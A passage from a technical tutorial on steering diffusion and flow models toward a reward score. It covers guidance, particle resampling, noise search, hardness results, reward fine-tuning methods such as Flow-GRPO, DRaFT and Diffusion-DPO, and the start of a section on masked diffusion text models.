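The flat score is an extreme case, but a slope within each cluster wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a completion sampled from a noisy image usually lands in the nearest cluster and carries little information about the others. The exact h accounts for every cluster. In this example, it equals the probability of finishing on the right plus exp(−λR) times the probability of finishing on the left, so it changes smoothly with the noisy state even though the score is flat. A scorer trained on noisy inputs could in principle learn h, so the failure comes from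 differentiating the score at sampled or predicted completions.

The same problem appeared on a two-dimensional checkerboard, where the score favoured one small region. Outputs of the exact tilt had a total variance of 0.46, but guided outputs had 1.93 with one completion and 1.40 with eight, because many stayed on distant squares. On FLUX.1-dev, the prompt described a diner with a neon sign, and a vision-language model scored whether the sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Damping improved the score slightly and best-of-N improved it substantially. An image whose early layout has no room for a readable sign is hard to fix later.

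### Keeping and copying promising images

Best-of-N uses as much computation on unpromising images as on promising ones. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead shifts computation toward the promising ones during generation, as it does for text. It maintains a population of noisy images, called particles. With a diffusion model, though, an ordinary scorer can supply each particle's value by scoring the denoiser's prediction of the finished image.

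Suppose four particles have predicted scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 at the first resampling, and λ = 1. Each particle's weight is the exponential of its score. Rescaling the weights to add up to four gives the average number of copies resampling should make of each particle.

| Particle | Predicted score | Weight | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 2.32 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.85 |
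| C | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The simplest procedure, multinomial resampling, makes four independent draws in proportion to the weights. A takes all four places 11% of the time and disappears 3% of the time. Systematic resampling instead lays the particles along a line of length four, with A covering 0 to 2.32, B 2.32 to 3.17, C 3.17 to 3.69 and D the rest. It picks a single random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4, and keeps the particles at 0.4, 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4, which gives two copies of A and one each of B and C. The average number of copies of each particle is the same as in multinomial resampling, but A now always leaves two or three.

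The next denoising step adds different noise to each copy, so the copies become different. A deterministic sampler would keep them identical. As with text, the weights at the next resampling depend only on how much each predicted score has changed. If the score of one copy of A has risen from 2.0 to 2.3 and B's from 1.0 to 1.9, their weights are exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35 and exp(0.9) ≈ 2.46. B gets the larger weight despite its lower score because A already received extra copies for its higher score earlier.

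SMC can also use guided steps. It then divides each particle's weight by how much more likely guidance made that particle's latest step, which corrects the bias from guidance if there are enough particles.

### What particles gain and lose

Singhal and colleagues steered several versions of Stable Diffusion with four particles, using ImageReward as the score, and returned the highest-scoring image. They resampled at only five of the 100 denoising steps, because an image changes very little from one step to the next. The table shows the results for version 1.5.

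| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.19 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.67 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Four particles | 0.90 | 0.54 | 8.1 |
| Four particles with gradient guidance | 1.29 | 0.56 | 55 |

Gradient guidance raised the score it was optimising but barely improved prompt-following. Using four particles improved both in less than half the time. With four particles, version 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) reached 0.63 on GenEval, compared with 0.58 for a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on human preferences.

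Most of the benefit came from having four images to choose from. Across four versions of Stable Diffusion, best-of-4 achieved 77% to 97% of the GenEval gain from steering with four particles. Resampling helped in every case, and it matters more when good outputs are rarer.

Copying can severely reduce variety, since after several resamplings all the final images may descend from one early particle and share its layout. A large λ speeds this up. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 10, so a lead of half a point multiplies a particle's weight by 148. They also found that basing a particle's weight on its highest score so far improved prompt-following more than basing it on the latest change in score, but could reduce diversity further.

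In *VASR*, Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this loss to multinomial resampling and use systematic resampling instead. They tested their method by steering a generator of small CIFAR-10 images toward chosen classes, giving every method the same number of network evaluations. A lower FID means the generated images are closer, as a set, to the target images.

| Method | FID | Average log score | Diversity |
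|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.256 | −0.27 | 0.531 |
| TDS: particles with guided steps | 0.418 | −0.04 | 0.486 |
| DAS: TDS with λ raised gradually | 0.205 | −0.54 | 0.532 |
| DTS: tree search | 0.180 | −0.30 | 0.540 |
| VASR | 0.132 | −0.21 | 0.541 |

TDS had the highest score but the worst FID and the least diversity, so a high score is poor evidence that a method samples the intended distribution. The methods differ in more than resampling, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

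SMC loses more diversity the more strongly it selects. In one text experiment, *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found only a small loss, with 71% of two-word sequences distinct under SMC and 74% under best-of-N. In another, *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) found that SMC scored higher only when it resampled more readily, which sharply reduced the variety of its texts.

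A user who wants one good image doesn't need a diverse population of particles. For this case, Shekhar and colleagues offer a deliberately biased version that gives all the extra copies to the highest-scoring particle. On text-to-image tasks with a large amount of compute, it scored within 3% of tree search and took about a quarter of the time.

### Searching within one image's path

In value-based importance sampling, the program draws several candidates for the next noisy image at each step, gives each a weight of exp(λ · predicted score), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Beam search instead keeps the best candidate or the best few. With either method, separate runs never exchange copies, so their outputs remain independent. However, always keeping the best candidate pushes every run toward the highest-scoring outputs, as tilting with a very large λ does.

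With ten candidates at each of 100 steps, the program needs about 1,000 denoiser calls and 1,000 scorer calls. Best-of-10 needs as many denoiser calls but only ten scorer calls. The extra scorer calls are trivial for a small classifier but prohibitive for a simulation that takes an hour. In their tutorial on inference-time methods, Uehara and colleagues show that a wider search keeps raising both the aesthetic score of images and the predicted stability of proteins. Both measures are predictions from trained networks, so they don't show how much the true objective improves.

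Candidates at a single step differ only slightly, so this kind of search is better at refining a layout than at replacing it. SMC can switch to another layout, but only one that is already in its population. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) argues that the starting noise is therefore the main bottleneck for demanding requests, such as a person standing on top of a car. If only one starting point in 1,000 leads to a suitable layout, four particles have about a 0.4% chance of including one. The number of particles SMC needs can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between ordinary starting noise and the noise that leads to high scores.

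One remedy is to search for good starting noise first. The program runs several chains of small random changes to the noise, each at a different value of λ. Chains with a small λ range widely, while those with a large λ refine what they have, and the program periodically swaps their states. With the same number of scorer calls, this method outperformed earlier particle methods at placing objects in specified positions and generating specified numbers of them.

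Karan and colleagues choose the starting noise differently for tasks such as filling in a large missing part of a photograph. They take a solution from any existing method, run the generator's deterministic sampler backward to find the noise that would produce it, and apply DPS starting from that noise. The new solution was usually more realistic than the first and fitted the visible part of the photograph better.

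### When exact sampling is out of reach

Better approximations of h can improve all these methods, but for some scores no efficient method can sample from the tilted distribution, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows for some scores whether efficient sampling is possible, assuming a perfect denoiser.

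Linear scores are on the easy side. If r(x) = b · x and λ = 1, the exact guided Stein score is

∇ log p⋆ₙ(x) = b/√aₙ + ∇ log pₙ(x + b · (1 − aₙ)/√aₙ)

The program shifts the denoiser's input by a known amount and adds a constant vector. It doesn't approximate h or make additional denoiser calls, and it works for any base distribution, however many clusters it has.

A quadratic score can be much harder, even if it depends on only one weighted sum of the pixel values (a rank-one quadratic). Moitra and colleagues prove this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 can, since 3 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. In their proof, the base model assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of d numbers, S is the sum of the signed numbers, and the score is −(d + 5) · S².

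A balanced split has S = 0 and so a weight of 1. Any other split misses by at least 1, so its weight is at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are at most 2ᵈ such splits, so their weights add up to less than 0.005. If a balanced split exists, a sampler for the tilted distribution would therefore almost always return one. The partition problem is NP-hard, so an efficient sampler would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which few computer scientists think possible. All the difficulty comes from the steering, because the base model is just a set of coin flips with an easily computed denoiser.

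The proof depends on exponentially large numbers in the list, and therefore in the score, so it doesn't rule out a method whose running time grows with the size of those numbers. It is also a worst-case result. Steering with the same kind of score is easy when the base distribution is Gaussian, as in the overshooting example.

Tractability depends on the sign of the quadratic. Rewarding a large weighted sum y is tractable because exp(y²/2) is the average of exp(z · y) over a standard normal z, which turns the quadratic tilt into a mixture of linear ones. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the idea to convex scores that depend on a few weighted sums. The running time grows exponentially with the number of sums but only polynomially with the number of pixels.

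They also show that replacing the KL penalty with a cost for moving each output makes concave scores tractable, including the hard quadratic above. The program draws an output from the base model and moves it to the point where the score minus the moving cost is highest. The resulting distribution differs from the KL tilt. In their example, the base model has clusters at −2 and 2, and the score peaks at 2. The KL tilt shifts weight to the cluster at 2, while the new method moves outputs from −2 to around 0, where the base model rarely produces anything.

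### What a claim of exactness means

SMC is exact in the limit of infinitely many particles, and guidance is exact if h is exact. This is consistent with the hardness result because the number of particles or the work of computing h can grow exponentially. Guarantees for practical methods also require strong assumptions. For example, *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) bounds the error of a method that gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outputs. The bound covers errors in the estimated values but assumes that the program can sample each reweighted denoising step exactly.

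Monteiro Paes and colleagues reweight the base model's outputs to estimate the best attainable score. If the tilt is mild, the same reweighted outputs also provide a partial check on a sampler. If the steered model's scores are higher or less spread out than the reweighted ones, the method is optimising harder than it should for the chosen λ. Matching scores are encouraging but don't prove that the images have the right distribution.

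### Which method to choose

The choice of method depends on whether the score has a usable gradient, how much computation each output and each scorer call takes, and whether good outputs form separate clusters. Scoring a few dozen unguided outputs can help show whether there are separate clusters. If the high-scoring outputs have a different layout from the rest, the method has to steer generation towards the right cluster. If the two groups have similar layouts and differ in colour or detail, guidance may be enough.

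| Situation | First method to try | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Slow score, such as a simulation | Best-of-N | Most runs are wasted if good outputs are rare |
| Fast score without a gradient | SMC with systematic resampling at a few steps | Outputs that share an ancestor |
| Score with a gradient, one cluster | Damped guidance from one predicted or sampled completion | σ needs tuning |
| Score with a gradient, several clusters | Best-of-N over runs with damped guidance | N sets how strongly the clusters compete |
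| Same score for many outputs | Scorer trained on noisy inputs, with lookahead | Training images unlike the generator's own |
| Linear score | Exact formula | Errors in the denoiser |

SMC also works when there are several clusters, if the starting population includes the good ones. When almost no starting noise leads to a good output, searching for good starting noise first works better than adding particles. As with text, fine-tuning is the better choice when the goal is stable and many outputs are needed.

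## Fine-tuning a diffusion model on a score

Guidance and search require extra computation for every image. Fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights once, and the new model generates images as fast as the old one. Reinforcement learning and DPO, both used to fine-tune language models, must be adapted to work on a diffusion model.

Both tools need the probability of a finished output, which is easy to compute for a text but not for a diffusion model's image. The model also gets only one score, after dozens of steps. Early steps set the layout and late steps set the texture, and the final score doesn't show which of them helped. Flow models add another difficulty because they usually generate deterministically. Reinforcement learning compares the results of several actions from the same state, but a deterministic sampler always takes the same one.

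Researchers get around these problems in four main ways. They apply policy gradients to individual denoising steps, weight the ordinary denoising loss by the score, backpropagate the scorer's gradient through the sampler, or train on preference pairs.

### Policy gradients on each step

In a diffusion model that adds fresh noise at every step, the probability of each step is easy to compute, because the step is a draw from a known Gaussian. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used this to build denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). They treat the noisy image as the state, the next image as the action, and the score as a reward that arrives after the last step. The policy gradient is then

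∇ E_q[r(x₀)] = E_q[r(x₀) · Σ ∇ log q(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ)]

where the sum runs over the denoising steps. The formula is the same as for text, with steps in place of tokens, and it needs no gradient from the scorer.

Each log probability is −‖xₙ₋₁ − μ(xₙ)‖² / (2σₙ²) plus a constant, where μ is the mean that the denoiser predicts and σₙ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. Suppose the predicted mean for one pixel is 0.50, σₙ is 0.10, and the sampled value is 0.56. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the mean is 0.06/0.01 = 6. The update moves the mean up toward 0.56 if the finished image scores above average, and down if it scores below average. The method therefore reinforces whatever noise preceded a good image. Most of that noise was unrelated to the score, so the method needs many images to get a useful signal.

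Black and colleagues used their method, DDPO, to train on up to 398 prompts at once. One of their scores was the size of the image file after compression, which a user can't request in a prompt because captions rarely mention it. Another compared the prompt with a vision-language model's description of the image. DDPO clearly outperformed reward-weighted regression, an older approach that retrains the model on its own outputs, each weighted by the exponential of its score. DPOK, which introduced another policy-gradient method around the same time, studied the effect of a KL penalty. It used a single preference score and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt.

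### Adding noise to a deterministic flow

DDPO needs random steps, and a flow model has none. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues add randomness in a way that preserves the distribution of images at every noise level. With v for the velocity at xₜ and Δ for the step size, the new step is

x_next = xₜ − Δ · [v + (σₜ²/2t) · (xₜ + (1 − t) · v)] + σₜ · √Δ · noise

Without the terms in σₜ, the rule is the ordinary deterministic step. The expression xₜ + (1 − t) · v is the network's prediction of x₁, the pure noise mixed into the image. The rule removes slightly more of that noise than the deterministic step does and adds fresh noise in its place.

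Liu and colleagues set σₜ = a · √(t/(1 − t)), where a controls the noise level. With t = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and a = 0.7, the image starts with 0.5 units of noise. The step removes the usual 0.1 units plus another 0.049, leaving 0.351, and then adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.221. The remaining and fresh noise combine to √(0.351² + 0.221²) ≈ 0.41, close to the 0.40 that a deterministic step would leave. The difference shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller.

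Each step is now Gaussian, so GRPO can be applied by giving each image's advantage to every step that produced it. The KL penalty also simplifies to a multiple of the squared difference between the steered and base velocities, because the two Gaussians have the same variance.

The training images don't have to look good, as long as their scores are informative. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and the standard 40 afterwards. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final score, though cutting the number to five brought no consistent further gain. With the noise level a set to 0.1, the model explored little and learned slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but values between 0.7 and 1.0 brought no extra benefit, and much larger ones degraded the images so badly that every score was zero and training failed.

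Besides the GenEval gains described in the introduction, Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of text rendered inside images from 59% to 92%. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects also improved on prompts for five or six, from 13% to 48% accuracy, so what it learned partly generalized to larger numbers.

### Training with noise and generating without it

Users normally turn the extra noise off after training, so the model runs under conditions it wasn't trained in. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 steps, using ImageReward as the score and slightly more noise than a standard diffusion sampler adds. On one set of prompts, the average score rose from 0.54 to 1.03 for noisy samples and from 0.38 to 0.92 for deterministic samples. Deterministic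 samples scored lower both before and after training, but they gained at least as much from it.

A longer run on PickScore gave a similar result. The score rose by about 1.6 with either sampler, and the two samplers' scores stayed within 0.1 to 0.2 of each other. Training collapsed around step 1,476, and the score then fell to 17.0 with deterministic sampling and 18.9 with random sampling. On FLUX.1, with a variant of GRPO that mixes random and deterministic steps, fully deterministic sampling scored higher than the mixture used in training.

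Sheng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap that grows with the noise level. The proof assumes that the sampler quickly pulls neighbouring paths together, which may not hold for real image models. The experiments are better evidence that turning off a moderate amount of noise is safe. However, raising the noise during training from 1.2 to 1.5 times the standard level lowered the final ImageReward score of deterministic samples from 0.92 to 0.77.

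### Weighting the denoising loss

Applying policy gradients to individual denoising steps requires a noisy sampler and a record of every intermediate image. It also pulls the model toward the next image on the sampling path, which contains random noise. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this noise adds variance, and that diffusion models should learn from scores the same way they learned from data.

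In pretraining, a flow model learns to predict the target velocity u = x₁ − x₀ from a noisy image. The same procedure works on the model's own outputs. The program generates an image, scores it, adds noise directly to the finished image, and trains the model on it more or less strongly depending on the score.

Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, give a theoretical reason why this is sound. Tilting the distribution changes how often each clean image appears, but the noisy versions of any given clean image keep the same distribution as in pretraining. The program can therefore use any fast sampler, keep only the finished image, and make as many noisy training examples from it as it needs.

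Reward-weighted regression already worked in this way and did worse than DDPO. Black and colleagues point out that its theory requires an exact log-likelihood, while the denoising loss is only a bound on one. Its weights are also never negative, so it can't push the model away from bad images. Choi and colleagues' reward-based velocity matching allows negative weights and adds an anchor:

Loss = ½ · E[w · ‖v(xₜ) − u‖² + b · ‖v(xₜ) − v_anchor(xₜ)‖²]

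The weight w comes from the score. A positive w pulls the model's velocity toward the one that leads back to the generated image, and a negative w pushes it away. The anchor is the velocity of the base model or of a slowly updated copy of the current model, and b sets how strongly training keeps the current model's velocity close to the anchor.

*DiffusionNFT*, an earlier method, looks quite different at first. It converts each score into a number s between 0 and 1 and defines a positive and a negative velocity on either side of an older copy of the model, as *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) explains:

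v⁺ = v_old + β · (v − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β · (v − v_old)

It then minimises s · ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − s) · ‖v⁻ − u‖². This fits the positive velocity v⁺ to good images and the negative velocity v⁻ to bad ones, but both depend on the same network v. Choi and colleagues expand the squares and show that this is their own loss with w = 2s − 1 and b = β − w, up to a constant factor and terms that don't affect training.

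For a single training example, the loss is lowest at v = v_old + (w/β) · (u − v_old). With β = 1, an image with s = 0.8 has w = 0.6 and moves the velocity 60% of the way to the target. An image with s = 0.1 moves it away from the target by 80% of that distance, and one with s = 0.5 has no effect. The weights w and b always sum to β, so the loss has a minimum even when the score is bad.

Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) regresses the velocity onto

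v_base(xₜ) + r(x₀) · (u − v(xₜ))

and treats this target as fixed when computing the gradient. Its update is the same as reward-based velocity matching with w = r, b = 1 and the base model as the anchor, provided that the images come from the current model.

RAM only approximates the tilted distribution. As the tilt strength increases from zero to its full value, the ideal velocity changes at a rate of Cov[r(x₀), x₁ − x₀ | xₜ], computed under the current tilt. The exact correction integrates this rate over all tilt strengths from zero to full, while RAM uses only the rate at full strength. The two corrections agree closely when the score has little influence, and exactly when the base distribution is Gaussian and the score is linear.

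The weighted methods need far fewer updates than Flow-GRPO. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) reports that its method is up to 25 times more efficient. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RAM reached Flow-GRPO's peak score in 50 times fewer training steps for composition, 48 times fewer for text rendering and 34 times fewer for PickScore, and each step took slightly less computation. These ratios measure how quickly the training score rises, and the images may not improve equally fast.

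Choi and colleagues also applied their method to Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Of the methods they tested, theirs had the best overall result on VBench, a video benchmark, and it used much less estimated training compute than step-based policy gradients. Scores for preference and visual quality can be higher for videos in which almost nothing moves, so they added a motion score, which improved both movement and the overall result.

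### Sending the scorer's gradient back

If the scorer is differentiable, its gradient gives the direction in which to change the finished image to raise its score, which is much more informative than the score alone. DRaFT, the method of *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), treats the whole sampler as a single function of the denoiser's weights θ. It generates an image, computes ∇ r(x₀) with respect to θ by the chain rule, and moves the weights in that direction, all without needing a probability. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, notes that DRaFT reached higher scores faster than reinforcement learning did on Stable Diffusion.

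*Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) describes two obstacles. The chain rule needs the network's activations from every step, and for a large model these don't fit in memory. It also multiplies the gradient by one matrix per step, so the gradient can grow or shrink exponentially. Over 40 steps, growing by 10% per step would bring the gradient to about 45 times its original size, and shrinking by 10% per step would leave about 1.5% of it.

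DRaFT-K therefore sends the gradient back through only the last K steps. According to the handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), going back a single step made training substantially more sample-efficient. DRaFT-LV averages the last step's gradient over several noise draws. ReFL, introduced with ImageReward, makes one late step differentiable and scores the denoiser's one-step prediction of the finished image. In all these methods, the gradient reaches only late steps, when the image's layout is already settled. Training can still change the layout, but only because the early steps use the same weights.

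*Adjoint Matching* (2024) reaches the early steps by a different calculation. It generates an image with a noisy sampler and stores the path. It then starts from the scorer's gradient at the finished image and carries it back along the path, one step at a time. The result gₜ, called the adjoint, estimates how a small change to the noisy image at level t would affect the final score. The denoiser then learns by regression to match

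v_base(xₜ) − (σₜ²/2) · gₜ

with scores measured in units of α. The minus sign appears because the velocity points toward noise, away from the finished image.

The noise schedule has to satisfy a special condition. In a flow model, the starting noise normally influences which image comes out, so some starting points lead to better images than others. The exact tilt would draw those starting points more often, but fine-tuning can't change how the program draws them. Adjoint matching solves this with a memoryless schedule, which Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, also use in their derivation. In the notation used here, it is

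σₜ² = 2t/(1 − t)

This schedule adds so much fresh noise that the finished image is statistically independent of the starting noise. No starting point then has an advantage, and the best model produces exactly the tilted distribution. After training, the velocity also works with a deterministic sampler. The schedule is the same as Flow-GRPO's with a = √2, so it adds about four times as much noise variance as a = 0.7. The noise level grows without limit near t = 1, which makes the sampler numerically sensitive at the noisy end.

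Passaro and colleagues avoid the backward calculation by assuming, more crudely, that a small shift in the noisy image carries over unchanged to the finished one. Their regression target is v_base(xₜ) − ∇r(x₀). As in RAM, the program adds fresh noise to the finished image, so a single scorer gradient can supply several training examples. Five sampling steps per training image were enough. On PickScore and HPSv2.1, they report better trade-offs between score, image quality and diversity than with adjoint matching or DRaFT-LV.

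Wang and colleagues organise the gradient methods by four design choices:

1. Whether the scorer sees the finished image or a one-step prediction of it.
2. Which denoising steps receive a gradient.
3. How much weight each of those steps gets.
4. Whether a late step's gradient may also flow into earlier steps through the image that connects them.

The paper's method, FlowBP, first runs the sampler without gradients and stores the path. It then recomputes a few chosen steps with gradients and treats the rest as constants. The scorer evaluates the actual finished image, memory grows with the number of chosen steps instead of the total, and the gradient passes through at most one of the problematic matrices. The simplest version omits that matrix too and adds up the chosen steps' separate contributions. Across three image generators, three versions of FlowBP beat earlier gradient methods on most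 measures of preference, quality and composition.

### What the methods have in common

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of these algorithms minimise versions of one loss. Let s be the steered model's Stein score at a noisy image, and s_base and s_old those of the base model and of the model before the current update. The loss is

E[C₁ · (‖s − (s_base + g)‖² + C₂ · ‖s − s_old‖²)]

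where C₁ and C₂ depend on the method and the noise level. The vector g estimates ∇ log h, the correction that exact guidance would add at each step. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the denoiser to produce the guided Stein score by itself. The formula covers DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, ReFL, DRaFT and adjoint matching.

These methods differ mainly in how they estimate g. DDPO and Flow-GRPO multiply the final score by the fresh noise from a step. This estimate is correct on average, but it varies widely late in generation, when the fresh noise is small and hardly affects the score. Methods that differentiate the score of a one-step prediction produce estimates that vary little but, like those of DPS, are badly biased at high noise. Many elaborate weighting schemes in the literature compensate for one of these weaknesses.

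Lee and colleagues used this analysis to simplify existing methods. For scores without gradients, they used more samples at the noise levels where the estimate was poor. Their version reached 97% on GenEval with about a fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, a refinement of Flow-GRPO. They note that DiffusionNFT is closely related but doesn't reduce exactly to their loss. Choi and colleagues' formula covers DiffusionNFT and connects it to RAM.

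The methods share a common form but differ in speed. *MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 100 updates of 1,152 images each. Its own method uses the scorer's gradient to propose small changes to each finished image. It accepts a change only if the gain in score outweighs the size of the change, then trains the model to make the accepted changes itself. Each row of the table shows a separate set of training runs, evaluated on the score used for training.

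| Training score | Base model | DiffusionNFT | ReFL | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.58 | 23.43 | 23.92 | 24.03 |
| ImageReward | −0.52 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 1.51 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.207 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 0.360 |
| CLIPScore | 0.239 | 0.298 | 0.308 | 0.314 |

ReFL, which uses the gradient, beat DiffusionNFT on three of the four scores. That is a modest advantage, considering how much more information a gradient contains. In another comparison, with each model sampled at the settings chosen for it, MEND reached a PickScore of 23.70 after 100 updates, while Flow-GRPO reached 23.52 after about 4,000.

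### Learning from preference pairs

Like DPO for text, Diffusion-DPO trains on pairs in which people preferred image x⁺ to image x⁻, so it needs no scorer or new images. DPO compares log(q(x⁺)/p(x⁺)) with log(q(x⁻)/p(x⁻)), but a diffusion model can't compute either one.

The method first replaces each image's probability with that of a whole denoising path, which is a product of Gaussian steps. The program can't easily find the paths that would have led to a given image, so it adds noise to the image instead. The loss now has the form −log σ(E[z]), where z measures how much the model has shifted toward x⁺ and away from x⁻ at one randomly chosen noise level. The average inside the logarithm would take many network evaluations per pair. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) identifies the step that avoids this, which is Jensen's inequality:

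−log σ(E[z]) ≤ E[−log σ(z)]

The program minimises the right-hand side, which is a bound on the exact loss, because it needs only one random noise level at a time. The bound can be loose. If z is 3 at half the noise levels and −1 at the others, the left-hand side is 0.31 and the right-hand side is 0.68. The bound penalises the model for noise levels at which it favours the wrong image, even if it favours the right one overall.

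The last step replaces the Gaussian log probabilities with ordinary denoising errors. Let e⁺ be the steered model's squared error in predicting the noise added to x⁺, minus the base model's error on the same noisy image, and define e⁻ in the same way for x⁻. The loss for one pair, as given in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), is then

Loss = −log σ(−κ · (e⁺ − e⁻))

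where κ combines the strength of the KL penalty, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level.

Suppose κ = 10 and the base model's error is 1.00 on both images. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.90 and raises it on the other to 1.05, the loss is −log σ(1.5) ≈ 0.20. Errors of 1.10 and 1.25 give the same loss, even though the model has become worse at denoising both images. Similarly, DPO on text tends to make both answers less likely.

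Diffusion-DPO also trains on noisy images that the model might never produce. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), the related method D3PO takes noisy images from the model's own denoising paths. D3PO therefore requires sampling during training, which Diffusion-DPO avoids.

Training on pairs has so far raised scores less than the online methods. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO beat a flow version of DPO by a wide margin, even when the DPO version collected new pairs during training. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Saini and colleagues report a PickScore of 20.36 for the base model, 20.96 for a recent DPO variant and 23.70 for MEND. This test favours MEND because MEND optimised PickScore directly, so the result is weak evidence of which images people would prefer.

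### Scoring the noisy images themselves

Flow-GRPO gives every step of a path the same advantage, so a bad step gets credit whenever the final image is good. A scorer that can rate unfinished images makes it possible to credit each step separately. Like the noise-trained scorers used for guidance, it serves as a value function.

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built such a scorer from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by removing the model's last three layers and adding a small network that outputs one number. The researchers trained it on 1.4 million human comparisons, adding the same level of noise to both images in each pair and applying the Bradley-Terry loss. After one pass through the data at low resolution, the scorer with pretrained weights picked the preferred image in 71.9% of test pairs, compared with 59.3% for the same network trained from scratch.

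At full resolution, the scorer's accuracy was 74.0% on clean images, 73.0% at a medium noise level (timestep 500) and 65.1% at a high one (timestep 750). HPSv3, which has 7 billion parameters compared with the scorer's 2 billion, reached 76.9% on clean images but can't rate noisy ones.

The training algorithm, Step-GRPO, starts from one noisy image and draws six candidates for the next one. It scores all six without waiting for the finished image and computes each candidate's advantage within that group. Because the candidates differ in only one step, any difference in their scores comes from that step.

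Zhang and colleagues compared Step-GRPO with ordinary GRPO, using the same scorer, the same generator and 24 samples per update for both. Step-GRPO's training score rose 2.5 times faster per training step and about 3.5 times faster per GPU hour. The difference in final image scores was smaller. Step-GRPO's images scored 10.28 on HPSv3 and 1.17 on ImageReward, compared with 10.07 and 1.14 for ordinary GRPO and 8.95 and 1.01 for the base model.

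The faster learning depends on the scorer's forecasts, which are least accurate at high noise, when the generator sets the layout. The scorer was also trained on noisy versions of existing images, so its forecasts may not hold for the generator's own images. The comparison used only one generator and only automatic scores. The same scorer can also be used without training the generator, by picking the best of six candidates at every step. This raised HPSv3 to 9.49 but made each image take 3.4 times as long.

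### What each route needs

Weighting the denoising loss is the better default when the score has no gradient, as with an object counter. It works with any sampler and has needed far fewer updates than Flow-GRPO. If the scorer is differentiable, gradient methods are also an option, and they were often even faster in Saini and colleagues' tests. Diffusion-DPO suits a team that has comparisons but no scorer it trusts.

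A laboratory assay is too slow for any of the online methods. Saini and colleagues needed scores for 115,200 images to make 100 updates, so a trained regressor would have to replace the assay during fine-tuning.

| Route | Scorer's gradient | New samples during training | Preference pairs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on steps (DDPO, Flow-GRPO) | Not needed | Yes, from a noisy sampler | Not needed | Every intermediate image, but activations for only one step at a time |
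| Weighted denoising loss (DiffusionNFT, RAM) | Not needed | Yes, from any sampler | Not needed | Finished images, and activations for one step |
| Backpropagation (DRaFT, FlowBP) | Needed | Yes, from a differentiable sampler | Not needed | Activations for every step that receives a gradient |
| Adjoint matching | Needed | Yes, from the memoryless noisy sampler | Not needed | The stored path, plus a backward pass along it |
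| Diffusion-DPO | Not needed | None | Needed | Activations for one step on both images, plus the base model's predictions |

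## Steering diffusion models that write text

Diffusion also works on sequences of discrete symbols, such as words, amino acids or the letters of DNA. A word can't be slightly noisy, so most of these models replace tokens with blanks, called masks. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of masks and fills in several at each step, in any order.

In training, the program masks a random share of the tokens in a finished sequence, and the network learns to predict them from the visible tokens. To generate text, the program draws a token for every masked position, keeps some of them and masks the rest again, as *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* describes. It usually keeps the most probable tokens.

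Suppose a sentence has six tokens and the program keeps two per step.

| Step | Draft of the whole sentence | Kept so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They went to Los York today | They □ to □ □ □ |
| 2 | They flew to New Angeles yesterday | They flew to New □ □ |
| 3 | They flew to New York yesterday | They flew to New York yesterday |

The first two drafts mix New York and Los Angeles because the network gives each masked position its own probabilities, and the program draws each word independently. If both cities are equally likely and the program keeps both words from one draw, half the time it produces a city that doesn't exist. Keeping only "New" at first avoids this, because the network then predicts the second word based on "New". Using fewer steps is faster but causes more of these errors.

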